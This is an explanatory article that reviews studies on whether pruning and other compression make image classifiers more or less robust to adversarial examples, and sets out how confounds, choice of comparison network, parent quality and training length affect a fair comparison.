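# Why studies disagree on whether compressed neural networks are less robust, and how to run a fair comparison

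## What the studies compare and where they disagree

Neural network compression makes a trained network smaller so that it needs less memory and computing power. Engineers use it to run image classifiers and similar systems on phones, cameras and other devices with limited hardware. One of the most common techniques is pruning, which deletes some of the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers have removed more than 90% of the weights in well-trained networks without losing accuracy on ordinary test images.

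In 2013 researchers found that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a deep network misclassify it. Robustness is the ability to keep giving the right answer despite such changes. Since at least 2018, several groups have measured whether compression alters robustness. Some found compressed networks easier to fool than the original networks, some found them harder to fool, and some found hardly any difference.

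### Pruning and retraining

Let $\theta$ be the list of a network's $p$ weights. A pruning method picks a mask $m$, a list of ones and zeros of the same length, and multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, write the ideal mask as the one that keeps at most $k$ weights and does the least damage to the loss $L$, the measure of error that training minimises:

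$$m^* \in \arg\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its correct label, and $\|m\|_0$ the number of ones in the mask. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, $s = 1 - k/p$. Some authors give the compression ratio instead, $1/(1-s)$, so a ratio of 8 means 87.5% sparsity. A network with millions of weights has too many possible masks to try them all, so pruning methods use different shortcuts. The simplest method deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values.

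Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in a layer. The weight matrix stays the same size but has zeros in place of the removed weights, which only special hardware can fully exploit. Structured pruning removes whole filters, channels, neurons or layers. The resulting network is smaller and runs faster on any machine, but it usually loses more accuracy at the same sparsity. Local pruning removes the same fraction of every layer, while global pruning lets the fraction vary between layers.

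A dense network has all its weights in place. A compressed network's parent is the dense network it was made from. Some studies also compare the compressed network with a size-matched dense network, which has about as many weights as the compressed one and is trained from scratch at that size.

Most pruning studies follow a recipe that Piras and colleagues trace to work by Song Han and colleagues in 2015:

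1. Train a dense network.
2. Prune it to the chosen sparsity.
3. Retrain the weights that remain, to recover the accuracy that pruning cost. (Many authors call this step fine-tuning.)

Some researchers go through steps 2 and 3 once, while others repeat them. In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) went through six rounds of deleting half of the remaining weights and retraining, ending at a ratio of 64, or 98.4% sparsity. "Lottery-ticket" methods depart from the recipe. They start from the hypothesis that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could have learned the task alone. Some of these methods reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and train again, and others search for a good mask inside a network whose weights are still random.

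### Attacks and the two accuracies

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the network gets it wrong. For a classifier $f$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon .$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the maximum allowed size of $\delta$, so its meaning depends on how size is measured. $L_0$ counts the changed pixels, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

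Most of the attacks in this literature use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows how to change each pixel to make the error grow. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget, an operation written $\Pi$:

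$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

AutoAttack is a standard ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. It typically succeeds against more networks than PGD, which is in turn usually stronger than FGSM. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. With gradient masking, for instance, the network's gradients are misleading, so the attack fails and the network looks robust even though adversarial examples exist.

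Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share after an attack with a stated method and budget:

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)=y_i\}, \qquad A_{\text{rob}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\}$$

A normally trained network can have an excellent clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of zero. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack (normally PGD) has already perturbed:

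$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The inner maximization finds the perturbation that most increases the network's loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. This is harder than ordinary classification and takes a bigger network. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* that even for handwritten digits, a network that is already good enough on clean images may have to be made four times as large. On that reasoning, pruning should hurt robustness before it hurts accuracy, but the measurements don't consistently show this.

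### The record

Studies of this question have disagreed since the first year. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reported in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* that moderately sparse networks resist attack better than dense ones. They noted with some surprise that two other groups working at the same time had drawn opposite conclusions. One of those groups was Wang and colleagues. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, count that group's 2018 preprint as the first analysis of the question.

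Later studies also disagree. Jordao and Pedrini (2021) reported a favourable effect of compression on robustness. Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, found almost no change. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that structured compression and robustness are fundamentally in tension. Related studies test corruption robustness, which is accuracy on images altered by effects such as noise, blur and weather rather than by an attacker. Among these, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, found both harm and benefit, depending on the pruning method.

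The test images come from a few public collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour pictures in 10 and 100 classes. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of the much larger ImageNet. LeNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet are families of convolutional networks (CNNs), the standard design for images before transformers.

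| Year | Study | Networks | Training | Attack or shift | Verdict on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Wang and colleagues, as Pavlitska and colleagues describe them | CNN on MNIST; Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 | Normal and adversarial | FGSM, PGD, a black-box attack | Lower after normal training; slightly higher with light pruning and adversarial training |
| 2018 | Guo and colleagues, with the set-up as Pavlitska and colleagues list it | Two LeNets on MNIST; ResNet-32 and a VGG-like network on CIFAR-10 | Normal | FGSM and a variant; two $L_2$ attacks | Higher at moderate sparsity, lower beyond it |
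| 2019 | Ye and colleagues | LeNet on MNIST; VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with normal training for comparison | PGD and a second $L_\infty$ attack | Higher than in a small network trained from scratch |
| 2021 | Jordao and Pedrini, as Pavlitska and colleagues describe them | ResNet56, MobileNetV2, VGG16 | Normal | FGSM, occlusions, other image changes | Higher |
| 2021 | Merkle and colleagues | Five-layer CNN on MNIST; VGG11-like network and ResNet8 on CIFAR-10; ResNet18 on Imagenette | Normal | $L_0$ and $L_2$ attacks; PGD | Stable or slightly higher with mild pruning; mostly lower with heavy pruning |
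| 2021 | Diffenderfer and colleagues | VGG- and ResNet-style networks on CIFAR-10 | Normal | 15 image corruptions, no attacker | Lower with traditional pruning, higher with lottery-ticket methods |
| 2023 | Vora and colleagues | ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG19, MobileNetV1 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Normal | Seven attacks, crafted on the dense network | About the same |
| 2025 | Barsbey and colleagues | Fully connected networks, CNNs, transformers | Normal and adversarial | AutoPGD, an automatically tuned PGD | Lower as structured compressibility rises |

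No study in the table repeats another. The closest to a direct disagreement is between Wang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues, who both pruned normally trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked them with FGSM, but reached opposite conclusions. Researchers also sometimes disagree about what a study did. Vora and colleagues list Jordao and Pedrini among those who pruned adversarially trained networks, whereas Pavlitska and colleagues and Piras and colleagues say that study used no adversarial training.

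Pavlitska and colleagues tried to reconcile the results up to 2023. They concluded that careless pruning can reduce robustness, but pruning within certain limits may preserve or even improve it, especially compared with a compact network of the same size. Results were similarly mixed for quantization, a form of compression that stores each weight with fewer digits. Across the experiments, they fairly consistently saw robustness fall first and clean accuracy follow once compression passed some critical ratio.

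The reviewers' most useful remark is that the favourable studies, by Guo and colleagues and by Jordao and Pedrini, both retrained their pruned networks and did not report results for PGD. The reviewers take the retraining as confirmation that leaving it out badly weakens robustness. Those two studies can't show this because both included retraining, though the reviewers also observed that most networks were more robust with retraining than without it. The missing PGD results are the bigger worry, because an advantage under weak attacks may vanish under a strong one such as PGD. However, Merkle and colleagues retrained their networks, used PGD, and still saw small gains at low compression ratios.

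### Why the verdicts can differ

Suppose an experimenter subtracts the dense network's robust accuracy from the compressed network's and gets a difference $D$. It helps to think of $D$ as a sum:

$$D = \tau(T, M) + b + e$$

The term $\tau(T,M)$ is the true effect of treatment $T$ (what was removed, by which method, from which parent) on measure $M$ (which attack, budget and metric). The term $b$ is the combined effect of everything else that changed along with compression, and $e$ is random variation. Two studies can disagree because any of these terms differs between them.

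Confounds make up $b$. These are factors that change along with compression and themselves affect robustness. The length of training is an obvious candidate. In the schedule of Merkle and colleagues, a network at ratio 64 has gone through seven rounds of training and its dense parent through one. Another candidate is data augmentation, which means training on flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images. Jordao and Pedrini fine-tuned their pruned networks on augmented data, according to Pavlitska and colleagues. The scale of the weights is easier to overlook, but Barsbey and colleagues found that networks trained to have larger weights overall, with no extra pressure towards sparsity, were easier to attack. They took steps to control the scale in their main experiments because the penalties that make a network compressible also tend to shrink its weights.

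Studies often use "pruning" for different treatments, such as deleting scattered weights or deleting whole filters. Removing half the weights from a huge network is also a different treatment from removing half from a small one. Diffenderfer and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about robustness for different pruning methods within a single set of experiments. Barsbey and colleagues mostly compared networks that differed in compressibility, rather than pruning them. They counted a network as more compressible if a few neurons or directions dominated each layer.

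The theory shows how much the choice of treatment can matter. Guo and colleagues and Barsbey and colleagues both reason from the Lipschitz constant, a ceiling on how strongly a network can magnify a change to its input. If the network prefers its chosen class to the runner-up by a margin $g$, and $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of that margin near the image, then no perturbation smaller than $g/K$ can change the decision. A lower $K$ is therefore good news for the defender. Guo and colleagues prove that when weights drop out at random, an upper bound on the expected $K$ falls as the sparsity of each layer rises. Barsbey and colleagues bound each layer's contribution to $K$ by a product,

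$$\text{layer sensitivity} \;\le\; \text{concentration factor} \times \text{overall size of the weights},$$

in which the first factor grows as fewer neurons (or fewer directions) carry most of the weight. So one analysis suggests that sparsity protects and the other that it exposes.

The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the size of the weights. In the theorem of Guo and colleagues, the surviving weights keep their old values, so the overall size of the weights shrinks as sparsity rises. Barsbey and colleagues consider the case where the overall size stays fixed but is concentrated in a few places. A real pruned network may fall anywhere between these cases, because retraining lets the remaining weights grow again. Both results are also bounds, and a bound can change without any change in the network's actual robustness.

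Whether a pruned network appears less robust than the unpruned one can depend on the attack used to test it. Merkle and colleagues found that heavy pruning reduced robustness to PGD, but under their $L_2$ attack at least one pruning method produced networks more robust than the unpruned one, even at high compression. Results can also depend on which network the attacker uses to compute the perturbations. Merkle and colleagues used the pruned network under test, while Vora and colleagues used a dense network and then showed the same images to its pruned versions. The second approach represents a realistic threat when the dense network is public, but it measures how well attacks transfer between networks. A pruned network could do well on such a test and still be just as vulnerable to slightly different perturbations.

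The remaining source of disagreement is chance. Training starts from random weights and visits the images in random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce networks that differ somewhat in robustness. Many reported effects are only a percentage point or two. Merkle and colleagues averaged five runs, but their ResNet18 results come from 256 test images, so one image changes a single run's score by 0.4 points.

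### The trouble with clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is hard to place in this scheme because robust accuracy cannot exceed it. An attacker may leave an image unchanged, so every image that the network already misclassifies also counts as an error under attack. Anything that lowers clean accuracy therefore lowers the highest robust accuracy the network can reach.

In a hypothetical example, a dense network has 85% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy, and its pruned version has 80% and 42%. The three-point drop in robust accuracy could come entirely from images that the pruned network now misclassifies even without an attack. Whether to control for clean accuracy, for example by using a dense network that also scores 80%, depends on what caused the drop from 85%. If deleting weights caused it, the drop is part of what compression does, and matching clean accuracy removes some of the effect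 under study. If a different training schedule caused the drop (or a rise), matching is more defensible, though training both networks on the same schedule would be better.

In practice, the pruning method and the fine-tuning that accompanies it can both change clean accuracy. In the ResNet18 experiments of Merkle and colleagues, global unstructured pruning raised clean accuracy from 85.6% to 86.8% at a compression ratio of 8, while global filter pruning at the same ratio lowered it from 85.4% to 79.6%. Both networks followed the same schedule, so the pruning method alone can evidently change accuracy. Vora and colleagues found that their MobileNet's accuracy rose from 79.2% to as much as 84.4% after light pruning, and they credit part of such gains to the fine-tuning after each pruning step.

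Two derived measures account for clean accuracy. The robustness ratio is $A_{\text{rob}}/A_{\text{clean}}$, and the robustness gap is $A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{rob}}$, in percentage points. The comparison still depends on which measure is used. In the invented example, the pruned network is worse by robust accuracy (42% against 45%), nearly equal by ratio (0.525 against 0.529) and better by gap (38 points against 40).

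### A common test for pruning methods

Piras and colleagues addressed much of the measurement problem by re-testing existing adversarial pruning methods under the same conditions. These methods are designed to make a network sparse while keeping as much robustness as possible. The team surveyed more than 50 papers and identified 26 such methods. The original papers used AutoAttack for only nine of them and relied mainly on PGD for the other 17, some of which predate AutoAttack.

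The benchmark uses two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and two architectures, ResNet18 and VGG16. Structured methods prune to 50%, 75% and 90% sparsity and unstructured ones to 90%, 95% and 99%, because networks tolerate the loss of single weights better than the loss of filters. This gives 12 settings per method. Piras and colleagues count 11 available methods, though the results name ten, four of which they ran in both structured and unstructured form. That makes 14 implementations and 168 pruned networks. They attacked each network with AutoAttack on the full test set, at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They also ran an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, which gives a curve of robust accuracy over all budgets.

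Piras and colleagues do not report results for all 168 networks, because some methods were not written for SVHN and did not train properly on it. They therefore draw their conclusions mainly from CIFAR-10 and use SVHN as a check. On CIFAR-10, two methods fell short of their published results by about 5 and 15 percentage points.

The design holds the data, architecture, sparsity and attack constant, which no comparison across the eight studies above can do. This makes it well suited to ranking pruning methods, but less well suited to deciding whether pruning itself reduces robustness. Every method in it uses adversarial training at some stage, so it includes no normally trained networks. The methods that start from a trained dense network also do not all start from the same one, so a pruned network's score partly reflects how good the original dense network was.

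## Choosing the dense network to compare against

Whether a compressed network counts as less robust depends on which dense network it is compared with. Most studies use its parent, the dense network it was compressed from. That comparison suits an engineer who already has a robust network, could deploy it as it is, and wants to know how much worse compression would make it. An engineer whose device can't hold the parent is instead choosing between compressing a large network and training a small one from scratch. For that decision, the relevant comparison is with a dense network the same size as the compressed one.

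Write $A_{\text{pruned}}$, $A_{\text{parent}}$ and $A_{\text{small}}$ for the three robust accuracies. The two comparisons are

$$D_{\text{parent}} = A_{\text{pruned}} - A_{\text{parent}}, \qquad D_{\text{size}} = A_{\text{pruned}} - A_{\text{small}},$$

and $D_{\text{size}} - D_{\text{parent}} = A_{\text{parent}} - A_{\text{small}}$, which doesn't involve the pruned network at all. If large networks are more robust than small ones, a pruned network can lose to its parent and still beat the small network. How much room there is for that depends on how much robustness size buys.

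### Why size matters more under adversarial training

Without adversarial training, making a network larger barely improves its accuracy under a strong attack. Ye and colleagues trained LeNets on CIFAR-10 at five widths, and the normally trained ones all scored below 1% under PGD. With adversarial training, their narrowest ResNet reached a robust accuracy of 34.4% and their widest 49.3%. Clean accuracy also depended more on size, rising by about 26 points from the narrowest ResNet to the widest, compared with about 11 points under normal training.

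*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) concluded that robust networks need considerably more capacity, meaning the ability to represent complicated functions, and gave the usual explanation for this. An ordinary classifier only has to put each training image on the correct side of its decision boundary. A robust classifier also has to put every permitted perturbation of that image on the same side, so its boundary may need a much more complicated shape.

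*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had earlier reported a similar result after varying a network from half to twice its normal size. Robustness peaked at an intermediate size without adversarial training, but with it, robustness kept rising up to the largest network the researchers could train, with some exceptions under iterative attacks.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimization to search for a small perturbation that succeeds. The proposed explanation is that larger networks have smaller gradients. Some of the benefit of size could therefore be an artefact of the attack, but probably not all of it, because in the AutoAttack benchmark of Piras and colleagues, eight of the ten unstructured pruning methods lose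 about 4.5 to 16 points of robustness on CIFAR-10 when ResNet18 goes from 90% to 99% sparsity.

### Pruning a large network or training a small one

Ye and colleagues ran both comparisons on the same networks. They built each architecture at widths $w = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and $16$, where $w$ multiplies the number of filters in every layer. The widest ResNet is an ordinary ResNet18. Halving the width removes about three quarters of a layer's weights, because the weights connect every input channel to every filter. The largest layer of the MNIST network has 12,544 weights at width 1 and 3.2 million at width 16.

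For this experiment they removed whole filters, so a network pruned from width 16 to width 4 has the same shape as one built at width 4. They combined pruning with adversarial training using ADMM, which alternates between two steps. One step trains the weights on adversarial images while pulling them towards a sparse target, and the other moves the target to the nearest set of weights with the permitted number of filters.

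The table gives their ResNet results on CIFAR-10 under PGD, for networks pruned from width 16. The parent's robust accuracy is 49.31%.

| Final width | Approximate share of weights left | Trained small from scratch | Pruned from width 16 | Pruned minus small | Pruned minus parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/4 | 47.28% | 48.00% | +0.72 | −1.31 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 44.99% | 47.19% | +2.20 | −2.12 |
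| 2 | 1/64 | 42.45% | 42.86% | +0.41 | −6.45 |
| 1 | 1/256 | 34.40% | 37.99% | +3.59 | −11.32 |

Every pruned network here is more robust than the small network and less robust than the parent. The other architectures and parent widths follow a similar pattern. Ye and colleagues report results for 30 pruned networks, using a LeNet on MNIST and both a LeNet and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. In robust accuracy, 29 of them beat the network of the same width trained from scratch, and the remaining one tied because neither had learned anything. Only seven beat their own parent, five of those on MNIST. An author could accurately report these results as evidence that pruning helps robustness or that it hurts, depending on which dense network they compare against.

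The pruned networks' margins over the small networks trained from scratch vary widely. On MNIST, adversarial training from scratch failed at widths 1 and 2. Both networks scored 11.35% on both clean and attacked images, which is the share of 1s in the test set, so they presumably classified every image as a 1. A width-1 network pruned from width 8 reached 97.31% accuracy on clean images and 92.16% on attacked ones.

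The width-1 network is evidently large enough to be robust, since the pruned network has the same shape, but the right weights are hard to find. Ye and colleagues first blame a lack of capacity, but their follow-up experiments support the explanation that training is the problem. They tried seven ways of initializing the width-1 network, with different optimizers and ten random seeds. Training succeeded only in rare runs with two of the combinations, and even those networks were much worse than the pruned one. It usually got stuck at the same saddle point, a flat place in the loss where the gradient is close to zero.

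A large parent therefore helps partly by giving the small network an easier start. In another test, they gave a small MNIST network the initial weights of the matching part of a larger network, then trained it adversarially without pruning. A width-4 network with weights inherited from width 8 reached 94.66% robust accuracy, compared with 94.27% for pruning and 91.38% for ordinary training from scratch. A width-8 network with weights inherited from width 16 reached 95.49%, compared with 95.44% for pruning and 93.51% for training from scratch. Both did as well as their pruned counterparts, although the paper's abstract says that small networks cannot become both accurate and robust even with inherited initial weights. That claim does hold at width 1, where every attempt failed. But inheritance was less reliable than pruning. A width-4 network with weights inherited from width 16 reached only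 91.63%, compared with 94.77% for pruning.

The two successes somewhat weaken the case for pruning itself, though an engineer who needs a small robust network may not mind where the benefit comes from. Pruning from a larger network also doesn't always give a better result. The width-1 MNIST network did worse when pruned from width 16 (87.79%) than from width 8 (92.16%), and the width-1 ResNet scored about 38% whichever network it was pruned from.

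The direction of these results is more reliable than the smaller margins. The width-8 ResNet trained from scratch has no better clean accuracy than the width-4 one (77.26% against 77.35%), which suggests that something in its training limited its accuracy. Ye and colleagues tried to be fair to the small networks, for instance by doubling the training time if the loss was still falling. However, they chose which checkpoint to report by its loss on the test images, which tends to inflate scores.

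### The gap to the parent

*HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows more fully how much robustness pruning loses relative to the parent. HYDRA starts from an adversarially trained network and learns an importance score for each weight by minimizing the loss on attacked images. It then deletes the weights with the lowest scores and retrains the rest. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD, with a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

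| Network and data | Parent | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 51.9% | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 55.2% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| VGG16, SVHN | 53.5% | 52.4% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet-28-4, SVHN | 60.1% | 62.8% | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 32.0% | not given | 21.4% | 13.0% |

On the small-image datasets, removing the first 90% of the weights lowered accuracy under attack by at most 2.4 points, and one network gained 2.7. Removing the last few percent lowers it much more. The loss at a given sparsity is also larger on a harder task, since 95% sparsity lowers accuracy by 3.2 points for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and by 10.6 for ResNet50 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gap remains under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, where the VGG16 parent scores 48.3% and its 95%-sparse version 44.8%, a difference of 3.5 points.

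Sehwag and colleagues also compare HYDRA with "training from scratch". At 90% sparsity, the network trained from scratch reaches 45.6% robust accuracy, 3.9 points below HYDRA. It appears to be a network of the original's full width with weights removed before training, rather than a narrow dense network of matching size, because the paper's appendix describes training networks from scratch at different sparsities.

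A narrow network and a sparse one can differ in accuracy even with the same number of weights. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020) reports experiments in which networks were widened while a fixed random mask kept the number of weights constant. Clean accuracy improved, mostly because of the extra width, until the networks became too sparse to train well. A study that reports beating a "small" network therefore needs to specify whether that network was narrow or sparse.

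### Strong and weak parents

The loss relative to the parent also depends on how good the parent was. Piras and colleagues publish AutoAttack scores for the parents in their benchmark, so it is possible to work out the loss for each method that prunes a trained network. These are the ResNet18 results on CIFAR-10 at 90% unstructured sparsity:

| Method | Parent | Pruned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
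| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | −4.08 |
| PwoA | 49.48% | 45.35% | −4.13 |
| RADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% | −0.74 |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | −3.58 |
| MAD | 43.50% | 41.10% | −2.40 |

HARP, which learns which weights to remove and how much to remove from each layer, produces the most robust pruned network. RADMM, the method of Ye and colleagues, loses the least robustness when pruning. Someone choosing a network to deploy should prefer HARP's, which is 1.72 points more robust than RADMM's, but ranking the methods by robustness lost would put RADMM first and HARP second to last.

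HARP's parent network scores 5.06 points higher than RADMM's, but its pruned network scores only 1.72 points higher. HARP therefore loses 3.34 points more than RADMM, and this difference comes entirely from the parents. To find out which method preserves more robustness, an experimenter would have to apply both to the same parent.

HARP's four-point drop also stays about the same as sparsity increases. Its ResNet18 scores 45.40% at 90% sparsity, 45.69% at 95% and 45.50% at 99%. If missing weights caused the drop, going from 90% to 99% sparsity should have made it worse, since that removes nine tenths of the remaining weights. At least part of the drop is more likely due to another difference between the parent and the pruned networks, such as the retraining.

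On SVHN the sign changes. HARP's ResNet18 parent scores 42.08%, and the 90%-sparse network made from it scores 45.39%, a gain of 3.31 points. It would be easy to report this as pruning making a network more robust. But other pruned ResNet18s in the same benchmark exceed 47%, and the best reaches 47.43%. A pruned network is just a dense network with some weights at zero, so for any architecture

$$\max_{\theta} A_{\text{rob}}(\theta) \;\ge\; \max_{\theta,\, m} A_{\text{rob}}(\theta \odot m).$$

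Some setting of the dense ResNet18's weights must therefore reach at least 47.43%, and HARP's parent fell at least 5.35 points short of that. Whenever a pruned network is more robust than its parent, the parent's training failed to find the most robust weights available. Pruning may still have helped find better ones. Ye and colleagues suggest that sparsity reduces overfitting, which is worse under adversarial training than under normal training. But the retraining alone could also have produced the gain, and only training the dense network further would distinguish the two explanations.

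Sehwag and colleagues take a similar view of their own gains, which they read as a sign that robust training of the dense networks could still be improved. Their VGG16 experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. They pruned one parent trained with a newer recipe that used 500,000 extra images, and another with the older recipe of Mądry and colleagues. Piras and colleagues later ran HYDRA without the extra images. All four rows below show HYDRA:

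| Training | Attack | Sparsity | Parent | Pruned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe, extra images | PGD | 90% | 51.9% | 49.5% | −2.4 |
| Older recipe | PGD | 90% | 44.2% | 45.1% | +0.9 |
| Newer recipe, extra images | AutoAttack | 95% | 48.3% | 44.8% | −3.5 |
| Benchmark, no extra images | AutoAttack | 95% | 42.78% | 42.61% | −0.17 |

The pruning method appears to reduce robustness when the parent is strong, and to preserve or even improve it when the parent is weak. Yet in each pair, the network pruned from the stronger parent is more robust. The training recipe was also used for retraining, so these pairs don't isolate the parent's effect, but they show that a gain over a weak parent is poor evidence that the final network is robust.

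Comparing a pruned network with another study's dense network is even more misleading. In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reran HARP with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. Their ResNet18 reached 49.47% under AutoAttack at 90% sparsity, about four points above the earlier benchmark's result. Comparing that score with the 49.48% of the benchmark's dense parent would suggest that 90% of the weights can be removed with almost no loss of robustness. At 99% sparsity, the rerun scored 42.24%, below the benchmark's 45.50%. Measuring either rerun score against the benchmark's dense network would be a mistake, because the rerun's networks were not pruned from it.

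*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that its 80%-sparse network beats a dense baseline at nearly every attack strength on PACS and OfficeHome, two collections of images in several visual styles. But the dense network had ordinary training, while the sparse one came from a method designed to cope with changes of style. The result could be due to that method as easily as to the sparsity. Training a dense network with the same objective would help to separate the two effects.

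*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) uses a cleaner design to compare a pruned network with the dense network it came from. The researchers adversarially train a network, delete 20% to 80% of its weights, and retrain it with the same settings.

### What "90% sparse" leaves behind

Sparsity is a share of the parent, so its meaning changes with the parent's size. Ye and colleagues' ResNets show this neatly, because each halving of width removes about 75% of the weights. Going from width 16 to 8 costs 1.31 points of robust accuracy relative to the parent. From 8 to 4 it costs 1.79, from 4 to 2 it costs 1.85, and from 2 to 1 it costs 4.55. A large parent has surplus capacity, and much of the early pruning removes weights it could spare. (Diffenderfer and colleagues raise the same issue about overparameterized parents for image corruptions.)

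HYDRA prunes two WideResNets to 90% sparsity, but only the narrower one ends up really small. It reports a loss of only 0.3 points for WideResNet-28-10, which is two and a half times as wide as WideResNet-28-4. For the narrower network, the text gives a loss of 1.4 points, but the results imply 2.0. (The 1.4 matches HYDRA's lead over simple magnitude pruning, so it may be a slip.) The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the wider network still has more than half as many weights after pruning as the narrower one had before it.

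A study should therefore give the number of weights that remain, as well as the percentage removed. It should also give the number of operations, because the two can diverge. For a convolutional layer with $C_{\text{in}}$ input channels, $C_{\text{out}}$ filters of size $k \times k$ and an output of $H \times W$ positions,

$$\text{weights} = k^2 C_{\text{in}} C_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{multiplications} = H W \times k^2 C_{\text{in}} C_{\text{out}}.$$

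In a VGG16 for 32×32 images, the first block applies each weight at 1,024 positions, while the last block applies each weight at only four. So two networks with the same sparsity can need very different amounts of computation, depending on which layers the weights were removed from.

If the compression includes quantization, the size in bits matters too. Sehwag and colleagues could store their pruned weights in 8 bits each while losing less than half a point, which makes the network four times smaller without changing its sparsity. In *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019) combine pruning and quantization with factorization, which replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller or sparser ones. They write each matrix as $W = UV + C$ and limit the total number of nonzero entries in $U$, $V$ and $C$. The resulting $W$ may have few zeros even though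 it takes little space to store, so its sparsity would be a misleading measure of size. They list the size of each original network in both parameters and bits. Their ResNet34 for CIFAR-10, for example, has 21 million parameters and takes up about 680 million bits.

Finally, a study needs to report the parent's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under the same attack used on the pruned network, and compare both with the best known results for that architecture and dataset. Public leaderboards such as RobustBench make this fairly easy for common networks. The comparison should separate results that used extra training images from those that didn't, since HYDRA's VGG16 parent scored 48.3% under AutoAttack with extra images and 42.78% in the benchmark without them. If the parent scores several points below the best comparable result, the study can still be valid, but any gain after pruning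 is hard to attribute to the pruning itself.

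## Matching the training each network receives

Even with a strong parent, a pruned network usually differs from it in more than its missing weights. The standard recipe retrains the pruned network, so it has had more gradient steps (the small adjustments that training makes to the weights after each batch of images). It has often followed a different learning-rate schedule too. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, and most schedules lower it during training. These differences are confounds and form part of the term $b$ in the earlier sum.

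### Counting the epochs

In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) show how large the difference can get. They train a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, or passes through the training images. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at epoch 80 and again at 120. After removing some weights, they reset the learning rate to its value at epoch 10 and repeat the rest of the schedule, which takes another 150 epochs. This method is called learning-rate rewinding.

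Each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, so after $r$ rounds

$$\text{share of weights left} = 0.8^r, \qquad \text{total epochs} = 160 + 150r .$$

Reaching 90% sparsity takes 11 rounds, since ten rounds leave 10.7% of the weights and eleven leave 8.6%. One-shot pruning removes all the unwanted weights together and needs only one round of retraining. With 48,000 training images in batches of 128, each epoch has 375 gradient steps, which gives these totals:

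| Network | Rounds of retraining | Total epochs | Epochs at the highest learning rate | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense parent | 0 | 160 | 80 | 60,000 |
| Pruned in one shot | 1 | 310 | 150 | 116,250 |
| Pruned iteratively to 91.4% sparsity | 11 | 1,810 | 850 | 678,750 |

The iteratively pruned network has had more than eleven times as much training as its parent, and the gap grows as more weights are removed. The sparsest VGG16 that still beat the dense one on clean images had 99.08% of its weights removed, which takes 21 rounds of pruning, or 3,310 epochs of training.

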